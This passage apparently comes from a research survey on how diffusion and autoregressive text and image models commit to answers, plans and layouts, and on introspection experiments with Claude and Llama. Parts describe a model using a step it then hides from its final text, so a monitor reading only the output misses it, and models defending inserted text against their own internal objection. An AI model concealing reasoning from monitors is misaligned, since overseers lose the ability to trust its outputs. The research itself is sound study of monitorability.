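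The researchers also tried frontier gating, which lets the decoder fill only blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost blank. With the step-by-step prompt, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 74.3 to 83.2 percent. With the simpler prompt, it corrected 59.5 percent of the wrong responses in which the answer had come first, but only 16.4 percent of the other wrong responses. This suggests that early answers caused some of the errors, though the two groups of problems may have differed in other ways.

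The amount of space also matters. The table shows, for MATH-500, how much of the reasoning the unrestricted decoder wrote after the answer and how many percentage points gating added to accuracy.

| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B, reasoning after the answer | LLaDA-8B, gain from gating | Dream-7B, reasoning after the answer | Dream-7B, gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 2% | 3.2 |
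| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 1% | 5.3 |

On a short canvas, LLaDA-8B fixes the answer early and fills most of the remaining space with text around a conclusion it can no longer change. It doesn't do this on a long canvas, where gating stops helping. Dream-7B rarely writes much after the answer, so its gains must have another cause.

There is also evidence that the confidence rule can protect a model from answering too soon. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid a few numbers in distracting text and asked for the result of a formula, with the answer printed before the reasoning. The table shows the step, out of 256, by which LLaDA had filled in the whole answer.

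| Formula | Filling from left to right | Keeping the most confident guesses |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

The network was less confident about harder answers, so the decoder left them until later. When the models had to answer first, LLaDA lost at most 14 percent of its accuracy on any of the three benchmarks, while Dream lost up to about 46 percent and Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, lost up to 67 percent. LLaDA still got only one answer right on the hardest formula, so waiting doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

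LLaDA fixed about three times as many answers early on MATH-500 as on the easier GSM8K, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty alone set the order. The decoder's settings also affect the order. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces LLaDA on one GSM8K problem. With blocks of 32 tokens, LLaDA filled the canvas cleanly from left to right, but without blocks it left whole spans of the arithmetic blank after the text around them was in place. An answer-first rate therefore depends on the decoder, prompt and canvas as well as the model.

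### Order costs more than speed

Diffusion models are attractive partly because they can fill several blanks per pass, but doing so might also cause their errors. Makarov and colleagues separated the number of tokens filled per step from the order in which the decoder fills them. The table shows LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K with one of their two prompts and a single block of 256 tokens.

| Order | One token per step | Several tokens per step |
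|---|---|---|
| Most confident blank anywhere | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| Leftmost blanks only | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Filling one blank at a time did not change accuracy, but filling from the left more than doubled it. Some of the lost accuracy came from the end-of-text token. Far from the leftmost blank, the model's most confident guess is often that the text has already ended, and if the decoder keeps this guess, the whole solution has to fit before it. Allowing that token only at the leftmost blank raised accuracy from 35.5 to 57.4 percent. The remaining 25-point gain came from the order in which the other tokens were filled.

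In the four models Makarov and colleagues tested, the fallback filled only 11 to 35 percent of the tokens, but its choices started 61 to 72 percent of the failures that left-to-right filling avoided. The "31" in the baker's problem was one such choice. To test whether these choices caused the failures, the researchers returned to the first step where a failed run differed from a left-to-right run, changed only that step, and let the model continue. This corrected the answer more often than changing a similar earlier step did.

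Filling only from the left also slows generation only slightly, because few distant guesses are good enough to keep. Between 60 and 64 percent of tokens first reached a probability of 0.9 when they were within seven positions of the leftmost blank, and very few reached it 16 or more positions away. These models guess every blank from the first pass, but most of the distant ones are still undecided. This resembles Ma and Rui's result for autoregressive models on ordinary text.

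### Holding the answer back

Filling from the left delays the answer, but it also delays everything else on the right. To test the timing of the answer alone, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option questions. The canvas had 280 blanks for reasoning and one blank reserved for the letter of the final answer. In one condition, the decoder couldn't fill the answer blank until step 140, about halfway. In the control condition, the decoder instead had to wait until then to fill a reasoning blank that it would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

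| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat the matched delay by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points on two models and by 13.9 on Dream-7B. The delay gave the models no new information, so fixing the answer later must have caused the gain. Dream-7B started much lower and had more room to improve, so its larger gain doesn't show that it usually fixes its answer more prematurely than the other models do.

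Reserving a blank for the answer made the models fill in the answer earlier. LLaDA-8B did so about 2 percent of the way through, compared with 23 percent when it wrote freely on MATH-500. For Dream-7B, the figures were 0.7 and 42 percent. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over to ordinary writing. In Python programs, where the answer isn't separate from the working, gating brought no measurable gain.

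### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

DiffusionGemma refines random tokens instead of filling blanks. According to Google DeepMind, its decoder ranks the 256 positions at each step by how uncertain the network is about them. It accepts tokens in order, starting with the most certain, until their combined uncertainty reaches a small limit, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It reconsiders every position at the next step, so it can discard a token it accepted earlier.

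*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded the step at which the decoder first accepted each token in 600 responses. It summarised the order of acceptance with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for strict reading order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reverse order. The paper calls the model masked, although according to Google DeepMind's report it uses random tokens.

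| Task | Order | Pairs of tokens accepted at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 0.51 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% |
| Writing code | 0.60 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 11% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 72% |

For most tasks, the model tended to accept tokens in reading order, but not strictly. For JSON, a format of labelled fields, it followed almost no order. In the four tasks with longer text, it accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time.

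The researchers also list ways in which such a measurement can mislead:

- The unused end of the canvas fills with end-of-text tokens, which the decoder accepts very early. Counting them gave a correlation of about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards.
- An accepted token may not last. The decoder dropped accepted tokens 4,524 times, and only 220 of the 600 responses had no such reversals. The measured order is therefore the order of first acceptance.
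- Grouping tokens hides disorder. On maths problems, the correlation rose from 0.59 for groups of 4 tokens to 0.91 for groups of 64. After a smaller first run, the researchers had believed that the model worked in blocks of 16, and they withdrew that conclusion.
- Tokens accepted at the same step have no order among themselves, so part of the apparent disorder is only missing detail.
- Pooling different tasks can reverse a result. On maths, a correct response had the higher confidence about 75 percent of the time when compared with an incorrect one, and on factual questions about 47 percent, which is no better than chance. The pooled figure was 44 percent, which would wrongly suggest that confidence goes with error.

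The individual responses in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of whether the model settles answers before reasoning, which these measurements don't show. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model was almost certain after the first step that every position beyond about 55 would be empty, although most of the words were undecided. The finished reply had 50 tokens. The model had a rough length for its answer before it had the content, as with the reply lengths that Dong and colleagues predicted from activations, but here no probe was needed.

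In another test, Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. At step 4, the model's best guess was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the guess to 8. (The count is 9 if 400, which is 20 squared, is included.) An autoregressive model couldn't have done this, because it would already have written the 9. They also saw the model "lock in" an early answer and the text around it before the reasoning was complete, and they suggest that it can correct itself only while it is still uncertain about the answer.

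The finished text can also omit a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so someone checking only the final text would miss that step. Still, DiffusionGemma did about as well as the autoregressive Gemma 4 on a broad set of tests of whether a monitor can tell from a model's text what influenced its behaviour. The researchers note that the model writes long responses as many blocks, in order.

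### Evidence that arrives after the model has committed

If a model's early choices constrain its later ones, new information may come too late to help. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this on LLaDA, its successor iLLaDA, and Dream, using 150 four-option questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from more than one source. At step 20 of 32, they inserted the relevant facts into a reserved space on the canvas. At step 24, they either left the canvas alone, blanked out the answer, or blanked out both the answer and the reasoning, and then let the model finish.

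When the canvas was left unchanged, the models chose the right answer 41.3 percent of the time. Blanking out only the answer raised this to 55.6 percent, because the remaining reasoning steered the new answer back to the old one. Blanking out both the answer and the reasoning raised it to 96.7 percent. When the inserted text said that no evidence was available, blanking out both gave only 33.6 percent, so rewriting the response does not by itself explain the improvement.

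To confirm this, Liao and Li took reasoning from a run that had received the opposite evidence, copied it onto the canvas and had the model choose again. Accuracy with correct evidence fell from 70.4 to 54.0 percent. The same tokens in shuffled order did not shift answers in that direction. The experiment resembles activation patching, but it copies visible words instead of activations.

The decision also seems to be spread through the reasoning. In a smaller test, the researchers ranked the reasoning tokens by how much removing each one changed the model's current choice. Accuracy was 70 percent when they blanked out the answer and the most influential three-quarters of these tokens, compared with 99 percent when they blanked out everything.

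When the models wrote short answers in their own words, the result held for two of the three. Blanking out the reasoning as well as the answer raised exact matches from 8 to 54 percent for LLaDA and from 4 to 67 percent for iLLaDA, but only from 65 to 66 percent for Dream. Dream may depend less on its earlier reasoning when it writes freely, but the experiment doesn't show why the models differ.

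The results suggest clearing the reasoning along with the answer when correcting a response in progress. Starting again with the evidence in the prompt worked about as well, at 57 percent for LLaDA and 70 percent for iLLaDA. Both methods need trustworthy evidence. When Liao and Li inserted a false fact into the four-option questions, the models gave the false answer 90.0 percent of the time after a full reset.

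### The claim that diffusion lets a model revise early choices

Some researchers present diffusion as a way to avoid early commitment. In *DiG-Plan*, Li and Zhang (2026) studied tool planning, in which a model chooses the software tools that a request needs. They argue that an autoregressive model's first choice restricts the rest, whereas a diffusion model can revise its early decisions. In a controlled test, small networks of both kinds made ten attempts at each problem, selecting tools from a list of 23. Together, the diffusion model's attempts included 94.3 percent of the correct tools, compared with 32.0 percent for the autoregressive model's.

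This measures variety across ten attempts. It doesn't track whether the answer changed during any single attempt, and it doesn't penalise wrong choices. If ten random lists each included any given tool with a probability of one in four, together they would include 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.4 percent, of the correct tools on average. On single attempts, the two kinds of network scored about the same, 0.349 and 0.355, on a scale from 0 to 1 that does penalise wrong choices. The table labels the autoregressive model "greedy", and the model's best score in ten attempts was the same as its score in one. This suggests that all ten attempts were identical, although the text describes random sampling.

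Realistic requests provide better evidence. Using LLaDA or Dream to propose the tools raised the single-attempt score from 0.661 to about 0.73, though the proposers differed in more than generation order. Since the standard decoders for LLaDA and Dream never change a kept token, the improvement probably comes from choosing tools in a more flexible order. DiffusionGemma's change from 9 to 8 is better evidence of revision within one response.

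### Planning before wording

Another approach is to deliberately settle the structure first and leave the wording for later. *Planned Diffusion* (Israel, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single model. The model first writes a short plan from left to right, giving each part of the response a topic of up to three words and an approximate length, such as "definition" and 30 tokens. The program lays out that many blanks for each part, and the model fills in all the parts at once by diffusion. If later text depends on earlier parts, the model writes a marker that delays that text until those parts are finished.

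This is an explicit plan in Maar and colleagues' sense, and a person could read or edit it before the model writes the response. On 805 general requests, the method was 1.27 to 1.81 times as fast as autoregressive generation, but the share of responses that a judge preferred fell by 0.87 to 5.4 percent. Because the plan contains topics and lengths, it is better suited to organising a list of points than to settling the result of a calculation.

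Li, Shi and Yan (2026), in *When to Plan, When to Polish*, build the separation into the denoising. Their decoder fills groups of up to 16 neighbouring tokens while most of the text is blank, and returns to single tokens as the blanks run out. Training hides text in groups in the same way. Once the decoder keeps a token, it still can't change it. The researchers tested this on artificial passages that had to cover a list of topics in a set order, and checked which topics were already present in half-finished text.

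| Method | Topics present early | Topics present at the end | Defective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens throughout | 28.7% | 27.8% | 99.7% |
| Trained on groups, fills single tokens at the same pace | 57.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% |
| Trained on groups, fills groups early | 79.1% | 84.2% | 3.7% |

The improvement over single tokens throughout is hard to interpret because the single-token model hardly worked. The other two rows make a fairer comparison. Filling groups early put many more topics on the canvas near the start, but the finished passages covered only 1.5 percentage points more of the topics.

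## Image generators that draw in sequence or write a plan first

An image has no natural starting point, so the designers of an autoregressive model must choose the order in which it draws tokens, one at a time. That order determines which parts of the image the model must settle before it generates the rest.

### Two drawing orders

The older choice is raster order, left to right and top to bottom. A separate network turns each training picture into a grid of tokens, one for each small patch, and the generator learns to predict them in that order. Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, draws 576 tokens on a 24-by-24 grid. The sampler never changes a token after drawing it, so the top of the picture is finished before any of the bottom exists.

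Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, replaced this with a coarse-to-fine order. Their model starts with a single token for the whole picture, then predicts a small grid of tokens, then larger and larger grids. Each grid depends on all the coarser ones, and the model draws all the tokens within a grid at once. The grids add up to the picture. If f is the picture so far, in the network's internal form, and zₖ is the contribution of grid k enlarged to full size, each step computes

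new f = f + φₖ(zₖ)

where φₖ is a small learned filter. On ImageNet, this order improved the FID from 18.65 for the raster version to 1.73.

The first token of a coarse-to-fine model probably fixes little more than the picture's overall look. The model can't redraw a coarse grid, but every later grid covers the whole picture and can correct errors left by the coarser ones. A raster model can't make such corrections, because nothing it draws at the bottom changes the top.

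### Seven apples in two rows

Suppose someone asks for seven apples in two rows, and a raster model with a 24 × 24 token grid draws four apples above three. Each apple is 5 tokens wide and 5 tall, with the upper apples in rows 5 to 9 and the lower ones in rows 15 to 19. The first 96 tokens are background. The next 24 include the tops of the upper apples, which fix the number in that row at four. Tokens 337 to 360 include the tops of the lower apples, which fix the total at seven while more than a third of the picture is still blank.

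The model has to take the number into account much earlier than that. Four apples of this size take up 20 of the 24 columns. If the model made the first apple 9 tokens wide, only two that size would fit in a row, and two such rows would hold only four apples, so the first apple would already have ruled out seven.

A coarse-to-fine model might use grids of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens on a side, for a total of 341 tokens. If each token could show only one thing, the 4 × 4 grid could show two red bands but no gaps between apples. The 8 × 8 grid is the first with room for four apples and their gaps, so the model would have to settle the count there, or earlier if one token can describe several objects. The model draws all 64 tokens of that grid at once, so none of them can depend on what the sampler picks for the others. If the coarser grids have left open whether the lower row has three apples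 or four, the result may mix the two arrangements, just as a masked language model can produce "a accountant".

A diffusion model estimates all the apples again at every step, so it doesn't have to settle their number by the time it reaches a particular place in the picture. But the number in the prompt still has to take effect in the first few steps. Seven is small enough for that number to matter. For requests of up to eight objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yue and Vance found that changing the requested number changed the count about twice as much as changing the seed did when a detector counted the objects, and about one and a half times as much when people counted them.

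### Redrawing the lower half

Raster models do run into the problem with the oversized apple. *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that, when asked for eight bears, draw the first one large and then often leave out the rest. If a model is asked for four bags and the upper part of the picture already has five handles, it can't remove one.

The researchers tested this on Janus-Pro with prompts it had failed on the first attempt. They kept half-finished pictures that were still correct and had the model redraw the lower half repeatedly. Many completions were wrong although a correct one was possible, often because the model repeated or omitted objects. In one case, the upper half contained three of the eight bears requested. When the researchers added "three on top and five on the bottom" to the prompt, the model succeeded clearly more often, however many attempts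 it had.

The model could have worked out everything in the added words from the prompt and the three bears. Janus-Pro apparently did not do this subtraction reliably, which is evidence against a dependable hidden plan for the lower half. However, the researchers chose prompts on which the model had already failed, so the test is weaker evidence about easy requests.

They turned the finding into a method in which Janus-Pro draws four versions of the top quarter, a second model rejects those that can no longer satisfy the prompt, and Janus-Pro continues from the rest with a prompt that spells out a workable layout. Four candidates handled this way scored 14.4 percent higher on a standard benchmark than the best of eight complete pictures, with about three quarters of the computation. The screening is cruder than Newman and colleagues' method for mazes, because a quarter of a picture shows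 only the mistakes already made, whereas a blurred video shows the whole route. *ScalingAR* (2025) likewise describes partial pictures as visually unstable and choosing between them early as risky.

### How early the opening tokens settle the count

Activation patching can show when an aspect of a picture drawn in raster order becomes fixed. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". While Janus-Pro drew a picture from one prompt, Huang replaced its activations for the first image tokens with those from the other prompt's picture, then checked whether the finished picture took on the other attribute. The table shows how many of the 576 tokens had to be replaced before half of the pairs switched.

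| Attribute | Pairs | Tokens replaced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 8 | 48 | 24–352 |
| Position | 3 | 84 | 72–168 |
| Size | 12 | 163 | 128–327 |
| Colour | 11 | 186 | 156–220 |
| Material | 9 | 232 | 184–402 |

Forty-eight tokens fill the top two rows of the grid, which usually contain only background. If the figure of 48 is right, the model's choices in those rows already influence how many objects appear later. But that figure is based on four of eight pairs, and another check with only four usable pairs gave 120.

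Two other models give mixed support. In Lumina-mGPT 2.0, position switched after a third of the tokens and colour after half. In LlamaGen-XL, position switched after 16 of 256 tokens, but number could not be separated from colour, and only 20 of 450 pairs were usable for number because the model so rarely drew the right number of objects. The result for position is also weaker than it looks, because about half of the left-or-right pairs would switch even if the patch only disrupted the picture and the model then placed the objects at random. Huang ruled this out for colour and material by copying activations from an unrelated pair, but reports no such control for number or position.

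Even a precise figure would measure commitment, not planning. In LlamaGen-XL, Huang replaced the activations from which the model picks each token, so the run drew the other picture's opening tokens. This is much like giving the model the top strip of the other picture, which limits what can follow whether or not the model represents the objects to come. The model may still have done some planning when it produced the strip, since background drawn for three objects seems to differ from background drawn for two. But the word "three" might simply lead the model to draw a scene with more distance and smaller objects.

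Whichever explanation is right, intervening early worked better than intervening late. Huang took 183 prompts that Janus-Pro had failed and intervened in one stretch of the token sequence at a time. Intervening in the earliest stretch repaired 33 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent for the latest. In a separate experiment, a program searched for better activations at 16 positions and redrew the picture. On prompts that tested only the number of objects, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 57.5 percent when those positions were at the start and fell to 25.0 percent when they were near the end.

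### Whether a model represents what it has not drawn

There is little direct evidence on whether an autoregressive image model represents regions it hasn't drawn yet. Good pictures aren't enough to show that it does, because a model can keep a picture coherent just by continuing what is already there. Researchers could test this with a method like the rhyme probes. They would use a probe to predict the number of apples in the lower row from the model's activations while it draws the top of the picture, then compare the probe with a predictor given only the prompt and the tokens drawn so far.

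Huang trained a probe on Janus-Pro to identify an object's colour rather than the contents of a blank area. The probe picked the right colour out of ten 67 percent of the time. Adding the same colour direction to the opening tokens overrode a conflicting prompt in only 27 percent of trials, no better than a random direction. Adding it at every token nearly always overrode the prompt.

The closest thing to the missing experiment concerns language models that draw by writing code. *Autoregressive Mosaics* tested eight of them on 145 prompts.

 

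*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) reports that a probe could predict the layout from a model's activations before the model wrote any code. However, the probe could predict only the layout that the prompt implies, which all eight models shared. It could not predict how one model's layout differed from the others', although those differences were consistent enough to measure. For the apples, such a probe would predict two rows but not where this particular model would put them.

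Training experiments suggest that raster models could represent the parts of a picture they haven't drawn yet better than they do. In *Mirai*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the raster model LlamaGen-B so that its activations at each position also had to match features computed with access to later parts of the picture. The FID improved from 5.34 to 4.34. Those features came from a strong image-recognition network, which may have helped in other ways, but a version that used a running copy of LlamaGen-B instead still reached 4.49. If the model had already represented the coming regions well, this training should have helped less.

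### Subjects in coarse grids, and drawing one object at a time

For coarse-to-fine models, researchers have located where a subject enters the picture but not where the number of objects does. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position in each grid drew on the words for the subject in prompts such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest". They found that subjects first appear in certain coarse grids. When they gave the most responsive positions the text "a person" instead, the model left out Batman but largely kept the forest.

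The same swap, applied to violent content in the model Infinity-8B, cut detections from 1,282 to 251 over 4,703 prompts. It also made ordinary pictures worse, raising the FID from 29 to 46, so the positions it changed also affect nonviolent content.

Some generators can fill in their tokens in any order, and the order affects how many objects they draw. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Autoregressive Image Generation for Emerging Reasoning Properties*, changed only the order in a masked image generator called MaskGen. Their program compares the model's current guess at every blank position with the prompt and fills in the closest matches first. When asked for four vases, the model drew three by step 22 and the fourth by step 25, then filled in the background. With the same seed and a random order, it left most vases half-drawn and kept starting new ones.

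Ying and colleagues write that the model appears to recognise that a vase is missing, but a simpler explanation is that a network can count three finished vases more easily than scattered fragments. The network was identical in both runs, so the improvement came from what was on the canvas at each step. Ying and colleagues also report better counting scores on a standard benchmark, which suggests the vases were not a lucky example.

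### Writing a description before drawing

A model can also write its plan in words. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro to describe a picture before drawing it. The model receives the prompt with an instruction to imagine the picture, and writes a description. It then receives the prompt, the description and a marker that starts the drawing, and produces the image tokens in raster order. During training, the model made several pictures for each prompt, other networks scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring descriptions and pictures more likely.

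The average score on T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects and attributes, rose from 0.39 to 0.53. On WISE, whose prompts describe a thing without naming it, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.54. One prompt asked for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is. The trained model worked out in writing that this meant a tulip, while Janus-Pro failed to produce a valid picture. The researchers also trained each stage separately.

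| Stage trained | Colours | Shapes | Cultural knowledge | Variety of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Janus-Pro) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 6.98 |
| Drawing only | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 6.26 |
| Description only | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 8.18 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 8.20 |

Training only the drawing step produced nearly all of the gain on colours and shapes, but the gain on cultural knowledge depended on the written plan. Counting hardly improved. In published scores that Huang collected, the trained model drew the right number of objects on 32.5 percent of counting prompts, compared with 30.0 percent for Janus-Pro.

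OpenAI and Google have described their commercial image models only briefly. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation describes the model as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E diffusion models. Google's developer documentation for Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025, says the model reasons before it draws and can generate up to two interim images to test the composition. Neither description shows how much the final picture depends on such preparation.

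### Whether the picture follows the plan

Follow-up work usually assumes that the image depends on the plan. *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), for instance, describes the image tokens in T2I-R1 as realising the written plan. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested this assumption by replacing the plan while keeping the generator, prompt and seed the same. They used T2I-R1; BAGEL, a model that can write before it draws; and a pipeline in which the language model Qwen3-8B writes the plan for the diffusion model SDXL. The table shows how much each kind of text improved the score on WISE prompts compared with no plan, on a scale from 0 to 2.

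| Text supplied before drawing | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler as long as the plan | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One sentence from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| The benchmark's own description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

One sentence that named the subject and gave a few details did as well as a plan three to four times as long. The short sentence appeared to do better in the last two columns, but that advantage disappeared when a different model judged the pictures, so Xu and colleagues claim only that the short sentence and the long plan are equal. On prompts that BAGEL already drew correctly without help, its own plan added nothing.

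The researchers also changed individual details in the plans, and only the colour changes reliably appeared in the pictures. The generator made the same mistakes when they put the same sentences in the user's prompt, so the fault lay with the generator rather than the planning step. On a benchmark that states the composition outright, reasoning helped least with counting. A plan for four red apples above three others therefore predicts the apples' colour fairly well but their number poorly.

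Some of a plan may never reach the generator. SDXL's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, and when the researchers cut the plans off at that limit, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical to those made from the full plans. A similar test can check whether a particular line in a plan had an effect, by changing that line and generating the picture again with the same seed. If the picture stays the same, the line doesn't explain anything in it.

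A readable plan is most useful for catching a misunderstanding before the model draws. When one prompt asked for a bird embodying French heritage, BAGEL planned a spaniel in a palace. A user who read that plan could have corrected the animal in one line. On prompts where BAGEL couldn't name the subject, its own reasoning raised the score by 0.21, while a description of the correct subject raised it by 0.56, which suggests that such corrections work.

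### Drafts made of pictures

A plan can also be a picture, which avoids translating a layout into words and back. Yue and Vance's noisy grid of objects was such a plan, and it controlled the object count far better than the number in the prompt did.

*VChain* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plans a video by having GPT-4o work out what should happen in a scene, then draw and caption its key moments. Given a piece of ice on brown paper in the sun, GPT-4o inferred that the ice would melt and soak the paper. The researchers then briefly trained a small video model, Wan2.1, on those few pictures and prompted it with all the captions. In 20 test scenarios, the causal reasoning score rose from 33 to 62 percent. The captions alone raised it to 48 percent, so about half of the improvement came from the written part of the plan.

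Drawn drafts can also be wrong. In *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), a language model asks an image generator to transform a scene, then uses the new picture to answer a question. The researchers checked 120 of these pictures by hand, and 75 percent showed the requested change. The model answered correctly 87 percent of the time when the picture was faithful and 43 percent when it was not. Generating ten pictures and keeping the most faithful one raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on spatial questions from 51 to 59 percent, without changing the written reasoning.

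## Whether the model meant what it produced

A chatbot's own answer about whether it planned its words means little by itself, because the model learned from text in which people explain their intentions, and it can produce such explanations whatever happened inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also changed the model's activations to see whether its answer changed with them. Lindsey was also the first author of the couplet study at Anthropic.

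### A word put into the reply

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident.

Opus 4.1 could have concluded that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the conversation, since bread has little to do with crooked paintings. It could also have compared the word with what it had computed before the reply, which would be closer to remembering an intention. To tell these apart, Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the activations on the painting sentence,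 leaving the text unchanged. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 now answered that it had meant to say "bread", and gave as its reason a short story in which the word followed a line about a crooked painting.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs. Injecting the matching concept reduced apologies more than injecting an unrelated one did. Injecting it after the reply, during the question itself, had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models.

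The study's best-known success rate comes from a different test. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that a thought might have been injected and asked what it was. At the best layer and injection strength, the model detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 control trials. This test worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, while the "bread" test worked best just past the middle. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so the 20 percent figure doesn't apply to the "bread" test.

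Lindsey supplied the word in both versions of the "bread" experiment, so the model's first answer was right and its second was wrong. The experiment shows that the answer depends on the model's earlier state, and that someone who alters that state can make the model claim a word it never chose. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as acceptance even if the model then backed away from its explanation, as it did with "bread".

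Alternatively, the vector may have made the painting sentence seem to be about bread, so a model judging the reply afresh would find it reasonable. Lindsey allows for possibilities between rereading the input and consulting a stored intention.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, patched activations in Llama-3.1-70B instead of using artificial vectors. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. When they began the reply to the open request with "Haggis is", the model correctly reported that someone else had written the opening. Across five topics, the model gave this answer a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the reply was complete, they replaced the stored activations for the open request with those for the specific request. The probability fell below 0.01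 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite patch made the model deny writing replies that it had written.

The patched model may only have been checking that the reply matched the request, since the haggis request records what a user wanted. But before the patch, the model flagged haggis even though it is a good answer to "Think of a food", so it must have used something closer to its own likely choice. Llama did have likely choices. In 50 samples per open request, the chat-trained version returned to the same topic far more often than the base model did.

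Models' answers to such questions are often wrong. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open models Lindsey's question, and on average the models said they had intended 25.3 percent of the inserted replies. When asked about tampering instead, the models gave quite different answers. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text that went against its preferences in 9 to 35 percent of cases, with no false alarms.

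Researchers also dispute whether such results count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, planted a concept through the wording of the prompt, and four open models often mistook this for an injection into their activations. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that open models notice an injection but don't reliably name its content. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models still detected injections, with no false alarms, when the prompt penalised them for mentioning any concept, so a tendency to mention the injected concept can't explain the result.

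These criticisms concern the test in which a model looks for an injected thought. Judging whether a word was meant is simpler, since the model only has to compare the word with a record of its earlier state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models can use such a record. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected a concept that researchers had injected only during an earlier turn of the conversation.

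### An objection the model did not voice

Experiments with the Jacobian lens suggest that a model can defend text while its activations contain something like an objection. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where it had a clear preference, they started a new reply with the option it had rejected. Right after that option, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than when they inserted the preferred option or ran the same test on the base model.

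Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless argued for the inserted option in 88 percent of cases. When the inserted text was a factual error or an absurd choice for someone else, it did so in only 3 percent, and nearly always corrected itself or stopped. The researchers read "BUT" as an unspoken objection. It might also be the start of a caveat, which chatbots often add after taking a side, and the researchers do not report testing whether removing it changed the argument. Either way, the written argument is poor evidence that the model's own processing favoured that option.

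The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 long conversations in which another model had written Claude's part and let it drift out of character. At the start of Claude's turns, the lens showed "disclaimer" and "fictional", although nobody had asked the model whether the text was its own. The same words appeared when the prompt assigned Claude a role to play, but not when Claude was speaking as itself.

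The lens shows words that a model can report. When Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, for example, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered, and swapping in "Rugby" changed the answer. The lens also showed the planned rhyme "fight", so Claude could probably have named its rhyme if asked. Even an accurate report would not settle whether planning a word counts as having a purpose, and philosophers disagree about what a purpose requires.

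### Whether the end has to come first

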